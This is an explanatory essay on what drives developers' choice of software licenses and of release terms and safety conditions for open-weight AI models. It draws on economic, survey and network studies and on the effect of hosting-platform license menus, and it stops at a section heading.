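# What Drives Developers' Choices of Release Terms and Safety Conditions for AI Models

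## Release terms and the kinds of condition they contain

Companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models much as programmers publish software, by putting the files on a hosting site for others to download. A model whose trained parameters (its "weights") others can download and run is called an open-weight model. Release terms are the conditions a developer sets on who can get a model, when they can get it, and what they may do with it. They include the license, any usage policy, access requirements and timing. A developer cannot switch off weights that are already on other people's computers, so much of whatever influence it keeps comes from these terms. Some terms, called safety conditions, aim to reduce harm. Others protect revenue, and many are standard options chosen from a list.

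A small team releasing a language model on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for models, can upload the files without stating any terms, choose a well-known license from a list, or pay a lawyer to draft a new one. It can also publish a list of forbidden uses, require people to log in and request access, or hold back the weights while someone tests them. The team can combine several of these, but some combinations conflict.

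### What a license does, and what silence means

Copyright law gives the author of a work exclusive control over copying and changing it, and a license gives other people permission to do some of these things on stated conditions. *Licensing a repository*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that the owner of unlicensed code keeps all rights, and nobody else may reproduce it, distribute it or build on it. *No License*, a page of GitHub's license guide, adds that outside contributors hold copyright in their own parts, so once others have contributed, the original author needs permission too.

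Under GitHub's terms, anyone who posts public code agrees that other users may view it and "fork" it, meaning make their own copy on the site. These permissions are much narrower than a right to use, change and share the code.

On paper, then, publishing without a license is the strictest choice, even though most people who publish files presumably want others to use them. It is less clear whether this is equally strict for models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that copyright requires human authorship, and that weights may well fall outside it, although there is no settled precedent. If weights do fall outside copyright, both licensing a model and omitting a license have less legal backing than the same choices would have for code.

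### Policies, gates and delays

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. Unlike the license, it grants no rights, and its legal force depends a good deal on where the developer puts it. Meta writes the policy for its Llama models into the license. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and keeps a separate usage policy on its website that the models' documentation pages don't mention.

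Chae and colleagues doubt that the second arrangement binds anyone. Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute, so a policy that takes some of them back conflicts with it. A standalone policy also needs the user's consent, or at least fair notice, and US courts have generally been skeptical of terms presented only through a link. Their position paper argues for new licenses with the policy built in, but its point about copyright also weakens the case for that remedy, at least partly. Still, their narrower claim that a policy few users will ever see is weak seems hard to dispute.

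Hugging Face calls a model gated when its author has turned on access requests, so that a user must log in and ask for access before getting the files. The gate can give users the notice of the terms that a stray web page does not. It controls only the original download, though, and someone who has the files can copy them elsewhere, lawfully or not.

A delayed release binds only the developer, since downstream users do not have to agree to anything or even know about the delay. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, first published its GLM-5.3 model's scores on two tests of cyberattack skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the lab chose to release the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

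### Kinds of license term

Permissive licenses, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use as long as users keep the copyright notices. Apache adds an express patent license, which MIT lacks. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published its V4-Pro model under MIT, so any company with enough hardware can sell access to it in competition with DeepSeek. This example comes from 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu about how Chinese labs have been rewriting their licenses.

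Copyleft licenses such as the GPL also permit use, change and sale, but whoever distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms. *When and Why Developers Adopt and Change Software Licenses* (Vendome, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard case: a program that uses a GPL library must itself be GPL, while a program that uses an MIT library can carry any license, including a commercial one. For AI models, it is harder to tell how far this duty extends. A fine-tuned version (one trained further on new data) looks like a derivative. A smaller model trained on the first one's answers might also be one, as might the answers themselves.

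Non-commercial terms forbid making money from the work. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, released its M2.7 model in April 2026 under a license that barred commercial use without the company's prior written permission.

Use-restricted terms ban specific activities for all users, paying or not. For example, DeepSeek's license agreement for some of its earlier models bans military use, among other activities. Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) are the best-known family of these terms, and they also require anyone who shares the model to pass the restrictions on.

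Revenue-gated terms leave most users alone but require the largest to negotiate with the developer. The license on Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, applies its gate to companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, according to the clause quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models. The threshold applies to total revenue, so a large cloud provider can exceed it before earning anything from K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling model access stays below it.

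Real licenses mix these types. The GLM-5.3 license grants the usual permissive rights and adds one condition. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells model access and has aggregate revenue above $10 billion in twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use. This revenue gate also appears to be intended as a safety condition.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts licenses into seven categories, one of which, "ML License," includes both RAILs and Llama's license. Llama's license contains a usage policy and, as Toscano (2025) observes in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a limit on products with very large numbers of users. A count of "ML licenses" therefore doesn't show whether publishers wanted the ethics clause or the business clause, or simply took the license that came with the model they built on.

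### Why use restrictions and "open source" conflict

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the definition it uses to approve software licenses. Clause six of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that a license must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field, and gives business and genetic research as examples. The clause's stated purpose is to block license traps that would keep businesses from using open source software. But its wording covers every field, so a license that bans using a model for mass surveillance fails the test, as does one that bans using it in a shop.

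Clause five of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against any person or group, so Llama 4's exclusion of the EU violates it. Under the same clause, a license may remind users of export-control law but may not include that law in its own terms. Clause seven requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives the program, with no additional license. A revenue gate violates this clause because it requires companies above a revenue threshold to get an additional license. Clause ten is aimed at licenses that require a click to accept, because some ways of distributing software don't allow for a click.

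Whether this is a good rule for AI depends on what one wants the label to do. The OSI argues that software gets better when more kinds of people can join in. An approved license also means that a programmer who combines a hundred components need not check each one for a list of banned trades or countries. Chae and colleagues reply that some uses of powerful models are dangerous enough to forbid, and they propose a rewritten Apache license with a usage policy as an exhibit. Both sides accept that a developer who restricts uses cannot also have the label.

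Some developers respect that distinction. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source", and Willison gives it credit for this. Others blur it. Toscano describes custom licenses that borrow the language of open source (freedom to use, study, modify and share) and then add limits that contradict it. A model released under an approved license such as MIT may still not be open source AI, because the OSI's separate definition, published in October 2024, also requires code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe.

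### Three separate decisions

The research measures three decisions that people group together as "choosing a license": whether to attach any terms, which terms to attach, and whether to change them later.

Vendome and colleagues separated the first decision, adopting a license, from the third, changing it, by examining the full histories of 16,221 Java projects on GitHub. They looked for the commit (a saved change to a project) at which a file gained a license, and for any later commit that replaced one license with another. The median project got its license at the second commit, and three quarters had one by the fifth. The median license change came at commit 559. Developers usually adopt a license when there is hardly anything to protect and probably few users to please, and they change it, if at all, when the project has a history and dependents.

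Publishers who attach a license to their models appear to choose mostly from a small set. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) draws on more than two thousand license identifiers, but 11 licenses cover 90 percent of the 637,980 Hugging Face models that have one. The 90 percent figure excludes models published without a license.

Release terms can change in two ways. A developer may put new terms on its next release, as MiniMax did when it replaced M2.7's ban on commercial use with a revenue gate on M3 two months later. Or someone else may modify a model and publish the result under a different license. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts the second kind of change by comparing each derived model with its parent, so its "mutation rate" is weak evidence about developers changing their own terms.

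A change of the first kind also has less effect than it appears to, because standard open-source licenses are irrevocable and the old version stays available on the old terms. Jewitt and colleagues report that when HashiCorp relicensed Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, more than 140 companies moved within six weeks to OpenTofu, an independent continuation of the project.

### Who has to act

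Conditions differ in how many people must do their part before anything happens. The table sets out the minimum for each.

| Condition | Developer | Platform | Downstream user | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notices (permissive) | Includes the license text | Nothing | Copies the notices along | Acts if someone strips them |
| Same terms for derivatives (copyleft) | Includes the license text | Nothing | Releases changes under the same license | Acts if the user refuses |
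| Non-commercial | Answers requests for permission | Nothing | Refrains from selling | Acts if the user sells anyway |
| Use restriction | Writes it into the license | Can remove offending copies | Obeys it and passes it on | Decides whether it binds |
| Revenue gate | Negotiates the agreement | Nothing | Tracks its revenue and comes forward | Acts if the user stays silent |
| Security review | Runs the review | Nothing | Submits to it | Acts if the user skips it |
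| Gated download | Turns it on, handles requests | Enforces the login | Identifies themselves | Nothing |
| Delayed release | Waits and tests | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

At least one court has enforced the terms of an open software license. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan ruling that a company lost its permissive BSD license retroactively when it broke the terms, which made its commercial distribution infringement. Use restrictions on open weights are harder to enforce because the developer usually has no practical way to find out what people are doing with the weights.

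### The evidence and its weak points

Researchers have three ways to study these choices, and the most direct is to ask developers. Vendome and colleagues wrote to 2,398 developers and got 138 replies (5.75 percent). After the researchers screened out people who had no part in the licensing decision, and others dropped out, 52 completed the survey, so one person's answer moves any result by about two percentage points. All 52 worked on Java projects. The invitations went only to contributors to projects that had added a license late or changed one, so the survey missed developers who licensed at the start and kept that license, and those who never attached one.

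Researchers can study large samples by mining repositories, which means reading public records automatically. Vendome, Bavota and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,731,828 commits this way. Because commits show what changed but seldom why, they also read material from 1,160 projects by hand.

Data on the license terms of AI models are limited. Most studies rely on the license tag, which the uploader fills in, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no license file for 93.4 percent of the 6,664 models it checked. Tags also describe custom licenses poorly. Of the 765 different license labels that Jewitt and colleagues collected, 495 matched no recognized license, and they treated the label "other" as no license. Their main categories are still reliable enough, but licenses with newly written safety conditions are likely to be labeled "other" and so counted as no license.

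RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) reports that almost seventy percent of Hugging Face models carry no license, while 85 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined state one. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a count of repositories mostly describes models that hardly anyone uses.

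The third method compares behavior before and after an event, such as when GitHub added a menu of licenses to the page for creating a repository, which it announced in *Choosing an Open Source License*. Such comparisons come closest to showing cause, but only if little else changed at the same time, and on a fast-growing site the users change too. The problem is worse for model releases, where the terms and the model can change together. 虎嗅网 reports that users viewed MiniMax's license more favorably after M3 dropped the ban on commercial use, but M3 was also a new model, so any rise in its use could have come from the terms, the model or both.

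## How developers choose a software license

Researchers have studied software licenses for more than twenty years, far longer than they have studied release terms for AI models. Some explain the choice of license as a bargain between the person who starts a project and the programmers who might help with it. Others find that developers mostly choose the licenses that people around them use. Both explanations can be true of the same developer, and the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish between them.

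### What the licensor wants and what contributors want

In *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), the economists Lerner and Tirole treat the license as part of an offer. A person or company, the "licensor", has written some code and hopes outside programmers will improve it for free. The licensor picks a license, and the programmers then decide whether to contribute or spend their time on something else.

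In a working paper of the same title, Lerner and Tirole (2002) list what a licensor may gain from open-sourcing code. The licensor may enjoy the work, solve a problem at their day job, or build a reputation that can lead to job offers or venture capital. They may also make money, which Lerner and Tirole treat separately from reputation. A well-known project impresses employers even if the programmer's next job is unrelated to it, but the money comes only from a business built around the project, such as paid support or an add-on. A company may also open its code to escape a dominant vendor's prices.

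Contributors share most of these motives, though the founders are usually better placed to earn the money. Contributors also worry about what Lerner and Tirole call hijacking, in which a software company takes the open code, adds proprietary parts and sells the result. The original code stays free, but users may switch to the company's version, and the people who wrote much of it may have to pay for it and be unable to change it. Copyleft makes this harder because the company would have to release the source code of its version.

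The GPL is a stronger form of copyleft than the Lesser GPL (LGPL), which lets a proprietary program use an LGPL library and stay proprietary. Both reduce the licensor's chances of making money from related products, the GPL more so. A licensor who wants to build a business may therefore prefer a permissive license while contributors prefer copyleft. In that case, copyleft is a concession the licensor makes to get the contributors' help.

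The model puts this into two expressions. Contributors join if

a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ U

Here *a* is the project's known appeal and *c* is how restrictive the license is, which also measures how much protection it gives. The profit from related products, π(c), falls as *c* rises, and α is the weight contributors put on that profit. The term *b* is the contributors' own enthusiasm, which the licensor can't know in advance, and *U* is the value of the best other use of their time. The licensor puts a weight β on profit, at least as large as α, and chooses *c* to maximize

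(probability that contributors join) × [a + c + βπ(c)]

The licensor opens the code only if the result is at least as large as *V*, the value of keeping it closed.

In this model, the licensor picks the most permissive license if even the contributors would rather have the profit than the protection, and the strictest if even the licensor prefers copyleft. In both cases, a slightly more or less attractive project gets the same license. Appeal matters when the contributors want copyleft and the licensor doesn't. A project that programmers are eager to join will attract them under any license, so its licensor can keep the permissive terms, while a project with weak appeal has to offer copyleft.

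### A worked example

Suppose a company can choose MIT (c = 0), the LGPL (c = 0.5) or the GPL (c = 1). If contributors join, the company gets 1 from the project's appeal and *c* from protection against hijacking. It also gets a business worth 3 under MIT, 1.5 under the LGPL and nothing under the GPL, for a total of 4, 3 or 2. Contributors don't care about the business (α = 0), and their enthusiasm *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The three projects in the table differ only in *U*, which is 1, 2 and 3. The numbers are invented, but they follow the model's form. Each cell shows the chance that contributors join, times the company's total if they do.

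| Project | MIT | LGPL | GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong appeal (U = 1) | 100% × 4 = **4** | 100% × 3 = 3 | 100% × 2 = 2 |
| Middling appeal (U = 2) | 50% × 4 = 2 | 75% × 3 = **2.25** | 100% × 2 = 2 |
| Weak appeal (U = 3) | 0% × 4 = 0 | 25% × 3 = 0.75 | 50% × 2 = **1** |

The best choice moves from MIT to the LGPL to the GPL as a project's appeal falls. If the company could get a payoff of 1.5 by keeping its code closed, it would open the first two projects and keep the third closed.

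In every row of the example, the GPL attracts contributors at least as well as MIT does. But the weak project ends up under the GPL with a 50 percent chance of attracting contributors, while the strong project ends up under MIT with a 100 percent chance. Someone who compared only the finished projects would see fewer contributors under copyleft and might wrongly conclude that copyleft drives them away.

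### The test on SourceForge

Lerner and Tirole tested the idea on SourceForge, a free hosting site that opened in 1999 and was by far the largest of its kind. They downloaded records for 38,610 projects in May 2002. Only about 40 percent had complete information, and the main analyses use 15,509 of them. The GPL accounted for 72 percent of the licenses, the LGPL for 10 percent and the permissive BSD license for 7 percent.

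Researchers can't observe a project's appeal directly, so they have used indirect measures. Programmers who seek recognition want it from people who will read their code, so a tool for other programmers should attract more help than a game or an office program. Projects in languages other than English should find it harder to attract contributors because fewer people can join. Software for a commercial operating system offers more chances to sell related products, so its licensor should be less likely to choose the GPL.

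The table compares projects that were entirely under GPL-type terms with the rest. The coefficients come from a regression that holds the other characteristics constant. A positive coefficient means that GPL-type terms are more likely.

| Characteristic | Share of GPL-type projects | Share of other projects | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at end users | 62.3% | 42.0% | +0.32 |
| Aimed at developers | 57.3% | 78.5% | −0.24 |
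| Software development tools | 12.2% | 29.6% | −0.40 |
| Games | 16.6% | 12.3% | +0.05 |
| Internet software | 24.1% | 23.9% | −0.08 |
| Runs on Microsoft systems | 27.0% | 31.6% | −0.15 |
| Runs on MacOS | 2.8% | 5.1% | −0.36 |
| Project language German | 10.4% | 6.6% | +0.23 |

The firmest result is the difference between projects for end users and projects for developers. Lerner and Tirole estimate that a project for end users had a 23 percent higher probability of being fully GPL-type than one for developers, and the pattern held among both the earliest and the latest projects on the site. The results for games and internet software are weaker than summaries usually suggest. Games carried GPL-type terms more often in the raw counts, but the gap mostly disappears in the main regression, where the coefficient is about the size of its standard error. It is larger when they look only at the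 early or the late projects. For internet software, the raw shares are nearly the same, and a small negative effect appears only in the regression.

There is also a simpler explanation for the main result. Programmers often build developer tools into their own programs, and including a GPL library would put the whole program under the GPL. A developer who wants other people to use a library therefore has a good reason to choose a permissive license, whether or not the project needs contributors. Lerner and Tirole include this consideration in their model, but the SourceForge data can't be used to separate its effect from that of concessions to contributors.

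Lerner and Tirole then looked at activity in the 9,257 projects where SourceForge had records of contributions. GPL-type projects had an average of 2.7 registered developers, against 3.5 for the others, and fewer bug reports (9.3 against 13.0). A sentence in the paper's introduction gives the opposite result, but the abstract and tables both show more contributors for projects with less restrictive licenses. The gap remained after they controlled for the type of software. It fits the theory, but it would also fit if programmers disliked the GPL. Lerner and Tirole say they could only partly control for differences between projects.

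Their account of companies is more tentative. Companies should lean toward copyleft because contributors may distrust their intentions, and because they tend to open software that is already losing to a competitor, when the closed version is worth least. Their example is Netscape, which replaced the first license for its Mozilla browser project with a more restrictive one after programmers protested. But they found only 51 SourceForge projects that had clearly begun as a company's proprietary software. These projects leaned toward restrictive licenses, though the effect was never statistically significant, and in one version of the analysis the estimate was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.29.

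The model also assumes that licensors know what they want and understand the licenses, but many developers don't. The first assumption has some support from a survey of open source developers in *Determinants of the Choice of Open Source Software License* (Sen, Subramaniam and Nelson, 2008), which found that developers' motives, such as enjoying a challenge, were linked to the type of license they preferred.

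### What users prefer

Unlike the contributors Lerner and Tirole describe, most people who download a program never write code for it, and they have less reason to care about hijacking. In *Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest*, Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping (2006) studied both contributors and users across 138 projects, covering utilities, development tools and games. They measured user interest by the number of people who subscribed to a project.

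AcaWiki, a wiki that summarizes academic papers, reports that projects with nonrestrictive licenses drew more user interest over time. Projects with a sponsor also did better, especially if the sponsor was a nonmarket organization, and projects with both a nonmarket sponsor and a nonrestrictive license did best.

Stewart and colleagues got different results for development activity. They expected copyleft projects to attract more of it. According to AcaWiki's *Impact of License Choice on Open Source Software Development Activity*, Colazo and Fang make a similar case, using social movement theory to argue that copyleft gives people an incentive to take part. But Stewart and colleagues found no general effect of the license on development. Among projects with a nonmarket sponsor, more restrictive licenses were associated with less activity. That is roughly what Lerner and Tirole would predict,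 because contributors who already trust the sponsor don't need the protection of a restrictive license.

User interest also led to more development later, so a permissive license may bring in some contributors indirectly by attracting users. The 138 projects were split by license and sponsor, so some of these groups must be small. Still, for products whose publishers want users and don't need volunteers, the finding about users matters most.

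### The reasons developers give

Vendome and colleagues asked Java developers why they chose their first license. The 52 who completed the survey could pick from a few listed answers or write in other reasons, which the researchers sorted into categories.

The most common answer was the influence of the community, which 16 of the 52 (30.8 percent) chose. Ten (19.2 percent) wanted companies to be able to reuse the code. Eight (15.4 percent) cited a moral belief, and one wrote, "I always use GPL-3.0 for philosophical reasons." Five had to match the license of other software their project used. Nobody chose the first license because an outsider had asked for it.

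The first answer led the second by only six people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. Respondents could select community influence or commercial reuse from a list, but had to write in moral reasons, so 15.4 percent probably understates how common moral reasons are. The "community influence" answer also covers both following a rule and following what other developers do. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many Java projects, requires its own license on all of them, while a developer working elsewhere may pick the same license because other people seem to use it.

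Hardly any respondents described the kind of calculation in Lerner and Tirole's model, although a developer who wants companies to use the code is at least thinking about the effect of the terms. One respondent wanted some "free" license and chose Apache "without much consideration". Developers may still end up with terms that suit their projects by copying others who had already worked out which terms to use.

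### When and why developers change their minds

In the project histories that Vendome and colleagues mined, at least a quarter of the projects had a license in the first commit, which is consistent with a quick first choice. License changes usually came much later, though a quarter of them happened within the first hundred commits.

When Vendome and colleagues asked why a license had changed, 17 of the 52 (32.7 percent) said they wanted to allow reuse in commercial software, by far the most common reason. Four had changed the license because an outsider asked them to, although no one had picked a first license for that reason. Nine said that others had at some point been unable to use their project without a license change. The survey suggests that developers mostly have peers to look to when they first choose a license, but by the time they change it they also have users, some of whom work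 for companies with lawyers.

Six developers changed their project's license because of a library it used. One said that philanthropic funders had encouraged a move to the GPL. Four said they had only added a license that they had left out, sometimes by accident.

Vendome and colleagues conclude that projects tend to move toward less restrictive licenses. They tallied the ten most common switches between named licenses, counting each kind of switch once per project. Of these, 89 went toward fewer restrictions, such as from the GPL to Apache, 37 went from Apache to the GPL, and 57 were between versions of the GPL or between two permissive licenses. Switches between GPL version 3 and Apache were among the most common and were almost evenly split, with 25 projects moving to Apache and 24 moving to the GPL. So although a wish for commercial users is the leading reason to change a license, a fair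 number of developers later decide they want more protection.

### Following the people one has worked with

In *Networks, Social Influence, and the Choice Among Competing Innovations*, Singh and Phelps (2013) used 5,307 SourceForge projects to measure how much developers follow one another. They concluded that the most important factor in a new project's license was the type of license on existing projects socially close to it.

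The *Online Supplement to Networks, social influence and the choice among competing innovations* measures closeness between projects using 22 networks, one for each SourceForge "foundry", or group of projects. Two projects are linked if they share a developer. For example, someone who joins one project in January and starts another in February links the two. The new project is also connected, less closely, to any project the first was already linked to.

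Many people sign up for a project and never do anything, so where a project had no list of contributors, Singh and Phelps counted as developers only members who had sent at least ten messages to its mailing lists or made at least five code contributions. They also counted only links that existed before the new project began, because the administrator is the project's only member when the license is chosen, and people who joined later could not have influenced the choice.

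The timing rules out one error but leaves a harder one, called the reflection problem. People come to resemble their friends, but they also choose friends who already resemble them. Suppose a programmer who believes strongly in the GPL joins a GPL project, gets to know the people there, and a year later starts a new project under the GPL. These colleagues may have influenced the choice of license, but it is just as possible that the programmer's original belief led to both decisions.

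To account for administrators' hidden tastes in licenses, Singh and Phelps grouped new projects that were connected, directly or through other projects, and assumed that everyone in a group had the same taste. For each month, they paired new projects from the same group that had chosen different licenses, for example one GPL and one MIT. A shared taste can't explain why the two administrators chose differently, so the researchers tested whether the one who picked the GPL had been closer to earlier GPL projects than the one who picked MIT.

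This clever correction assumes that everyone in a group feels the same about copyleft. That would be surprising, since a group can be a long chain of people who have mostly never met. If the keenest GPL supporters in a group also work more closely with one another, some of the apparent influence is still shared taste.

The table gives effect sizes for different definitions of a restrictive license. Technical similarity means similarity in the kind of software, and a similar social role means a similar position in the network. The numbers are standardized coefficients, so they can be compared with one another, but they aren't percentages or odds.

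| License type of the new project | Social closeness | Technical similarity | Similar social role |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licenses GPL-type | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Some licenses GPL-type | 1.74 | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| All licenses copyleft | 2.14 | 1.45 | 0.18 |
| Some licenses copyleft | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.18 |

The estimated effect of social closeness is about one and a half times that of technical similarity. The characteristics that Lerner and Tirole studied have much smaller effects than the licenses on nearby projects. In the first row's model, the coefficient is −0.165 for software aimed at developers and 0.056 for games. Both have the sign that Lerner and Tirole expected.

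The simple correlations are less dramatic. Social closeness has a correlation of 0.21 with the choice of fully GPL-type terms, slightly below the 0.26 for technical similarity. Social closeness is clearly ahead only for the broader copyleft categories or in the full model, so how strong the social effect looks depends quite a bit on the modeling.

Singh and Phelps found that administrators were less influenced by the licenses of nearby projects if they had been on SourceForge longer, had worked on more or larger projects, or had more varied experience. Long-standing members were also less likely to choose GPL-type licenses. Larger and more successful projects had more influence on newcomers than small ones did.

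These findings apply to administrators who had someone to follow. SourceForge gained 21,220 projects in the two years that Singh and Phelps studied, and only the 5,307 in their main sample, a quarter of the total, had the social ties needed for the analysis. They adjusted for this selection statistically, but the results provide little evidence about how the other three quarters chose. Some of those administrators may have read the licenses carefully, and others may have taken the first one they had heard of.

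### What carries over to AI developers

People who upload small or fine-tuned models to Hugging Face are much like the programmers in these studies. They often work alone and start from someone else's model, as a Java programmer starts from a library, so the terms on that model may limit what they can choose. They also have little reason to spend much time on licenses. One would expect them to copy the terms they see around them, especially those of prominent models.

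Lerner and Tirole's theory is harder to apply to labs that train large AI models. Their licensor accepts copyleft because it needs volunteers. Outsiders can fine-tune a published model or write software that runs it, but they don't build the weights together the way programmers build a shared program. The lab pays for the expensive training and does it with its own staff. If the lab has no contributors to attract, the theory's central bargain, accepting copyleft in exchange for volunteers' work, no longer applies.

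In the economic model, a stricter license always lowers the licensor's profit, because the profit comes from related products that work better with permissive code. A lab may instead earn money by selling access to its AI model, and a condition that keeps competitors from selling the same access can raise its profit. Hijacking is still a danger, but in this case the lab is the one that wants protection from it.

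The lab does need users, and Stewart and colleagues found that users prefer fewer restrictions. This suggests that a lab with a weaker model would concede on terms, as in Lerner and Tirole, but by choosing a more permissive license instead of a more restrictive one. Suppose a widely adopted model is worth 2 to a lab under MIT and 4 under a license that makes large competitors pay. If the model is very strong, 90 percent of potential users might adopt it under MIT and 80 percent under the stricter terms, so the lab does better with the stricter terms (3.2 against 1.8). If the model is weaker and has many substitutes, the figures might be 50 and 20 percent, and the lab does better with MIT (1.0 against 0.8). This extrapolates from Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, and with so few labs it would be difficult to test in the way they tested theirs.

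Their point about which projects companies open applies more directly to AI models. A company gives up the least by opening software that trails a competitor's. Similarly, a lab whose model leads the market has the most to lose by letting others run it. A study of the terms on published weights therefore leaves out the models that labs kept closed, just as SourceForge left out the programs that companies never opened.

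It is less clear how far the findings on imitation apply to AI labs. There are few labs, they can see each other's licenses, and a lab that moves first may well set an example. But labs can have lawyers and executives review their terms, which makes them more like the experienced administrators whom Singh and Phelps found harder to influence. Researchers can't run the same kind of network analysis on a dozen companies.

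Copyleft is worth offering because it protects contributors, who may join a project for that reason. A safety condition such as a ban on using a model for surveillance, by contrast, mostly protects people who will never download the model. Users gain little from the ban and may worry about breaking it, so in Lerner and Tirole's terms it would have a downside for the licensor and attract nobody. The remaining reasons to add such a clause are conviction, as with the eight developers in Vendome and colleagues' survey who chose a license on moral grounds, and protection from blame or legal trouble. The SourceForge studies can't show how many developers would add one, because the site mainly accepted projects that met the open source definition, which doesn't allow restrictions on use.

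## Defaults, menus and templates on hosting platforms

Most developers choose a license while filling in a form on a hosting site, and the form's design has some influence on their choice. SourceForge, the site used in the economic and network studies, made every new project choose a license during setup. GitHub leaves the choice optional. The same developer could therefore release the same code with a license on SourceForge and without one on GitHub.

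### How a form changes a choice

A hosting platform can preselect an option, which developers get if they do nothing. If the license field is optional and starts out blank, doing nothing means having no license. A platform can also offer a short menu, so that developers have to look elsewhere for any other license. It can supply a license text and copy it into the project at a click, which saves developers from finding the right wording themselves. Developers can still upload any license they like.

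Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between forms that preselected an option and forms that required people to opt in. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied widely. Uptake rose significantly in 46 comparisons, fell significantly in two, and did not change significantly in ten.

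The effect has three common explanations: people may read the preselected option as advice from whoever designed the form, they may see it as the status quo, or they may not want to make the effort of changing it. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each study's design triggered each of these. Defaults worked better where the design suggested advice or a status quo, while effort made no detectable difference. The researchers warn that the ratings are rough and that few studies varied the effort much. If the finding carries over to licenses, a license that a respected platform recommends could gain from the recommendation as well as from being easy to select.

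Requiring people to answer can work nearly as well as preselecting an answer. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82 percent of participants agreed to be donors when the form preselected donation, 79 percent when they had to choose with nothing preselected, and 42 percent when the form preselected not donating. White adds that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent default effects. Still, the experiment suggests that SourceForge's mandatory license question would produce many more licensed projects than GitHub's optional one, even if developers on both sites felt the same way about licenses.

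### GitHub's 2013 license menu

In April 2013, Aaron Williamson, a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, reported that only about 15 percent of some 1.7 million GitHub projects had a clearly identifiable license in their top-level directory, according to Slashdot's *Most Projects On GitHub Aren't Open Source Licensed*. The Register's *Study* (2013) described the terms of most GitHub projects as "unclear, inconsistent, or nonexistent".

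GitHub had apparently tried a menu before. Bryant (2013) wrote on an Open Source Initiative mailing list that a GitHub employee had told her the company withdrew an early version after complaints from projects whose license wasn't on it. This second-hand account is plausible, because a short list helps people who don't much mind which license they get but annoys those whose license is missing.

In July 2013 GitHub launched a license menu, which researchers have since studied, and a website called Choose a License. Creative Commons, which publishes standard licenses for photos, writing and other content, already had a web tool for choosing a license and short plain-language summaries of each one. Fontana (2013), a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, reviewed GitHub's version. The menu listed about ten licenses, with "None" preselected, and appeared when someone created a repository with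 a README (the file that describes a project). If the user picked a license, GitHub added its full text to the new repository.

The website's front page featured three licenses, with MIT on the left, Apache in the middle and the GPL on the right. Fontana thought this layout reflected GitHub's taste, since the company's chief executive had published an essay in 2011 arguing for MIT. He found it odd to place Apache in the middle as if it were a compromise, because it is one of the most permissive licenses in use. He also objected that the site listed "No License" as an option, with summary points that wrongly suggested others could use the code commercially.

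Fontana also stated in advance how he would interpret the results. If unlicensed projects became much rarer and simple permissive licenses stayed popular, he would conclude that people who left code unlicensed had mostly been trying, naively, to give it away. If many developers used the "No License" option, he would conclude that they were avoiding licenses on purpose, though he expected their reasons to stay unclear.

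In figures GitHub published in March 2015, the share of public repositories with a license, excluding forks, rose sharply in mid-2013, when the license menu appeared, but the long-run trend was downward. Over the site's history the share had stayed around 20 percent, or about 30 percent with forks included. Willis (2015), in *GitHub unveils its Licenses API*, concluded that the 2013 tools had no serious impact on the problem of unlicensed repositories. He argued that GitHub had assumed people skipped licenses because choosing one was confusing, when the real cause was that its setup page let them skip the question.

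The jump probably overstates the menu's effect as well. GitHub counted a project as licensed only if it had a license file, which the menu creates. Terms that appeared only in the README or in code comments didn't count. If a developer who used to type "MIT licensed" in the README began using the menu instead, GitHub would count the new projects as licensed but not the earlier ones, although the developer had made the same decision each time.

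More than a decade later, most public code still has no license. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, searched more than 131 million projects across hosting sites and found no license in 83 percent of them. Earlier studies had reported 10 to 21 percent, but they covered only popular projects or software packaged for others to install.

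Popularity makes a bigger difference than the menu did. *Open source licensing by the numbers* (Balter, 2015), a presentation by a GitHub employee, breaks down the share of licensed projects by number of stars, which users give to projects they like.

| Stars | Share of projects with a license |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.71% |
| 1–100 | 25.44% |
| 101–500 | 64.58% |
| 501–1,000 | 72.31% |
| More than 1,000 | 77.23% |

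Everyone starting a new project saw the same menu, so the menu can't explain a gap this wide. Users ask about a project's terms, and having a license may itself attract users. Many projects at the bottom of the table were never meant for anyone but their owners. One reader commented under Willis's article that some of his unlicensed repositories held his English homework.

### Why few developers credit the menu

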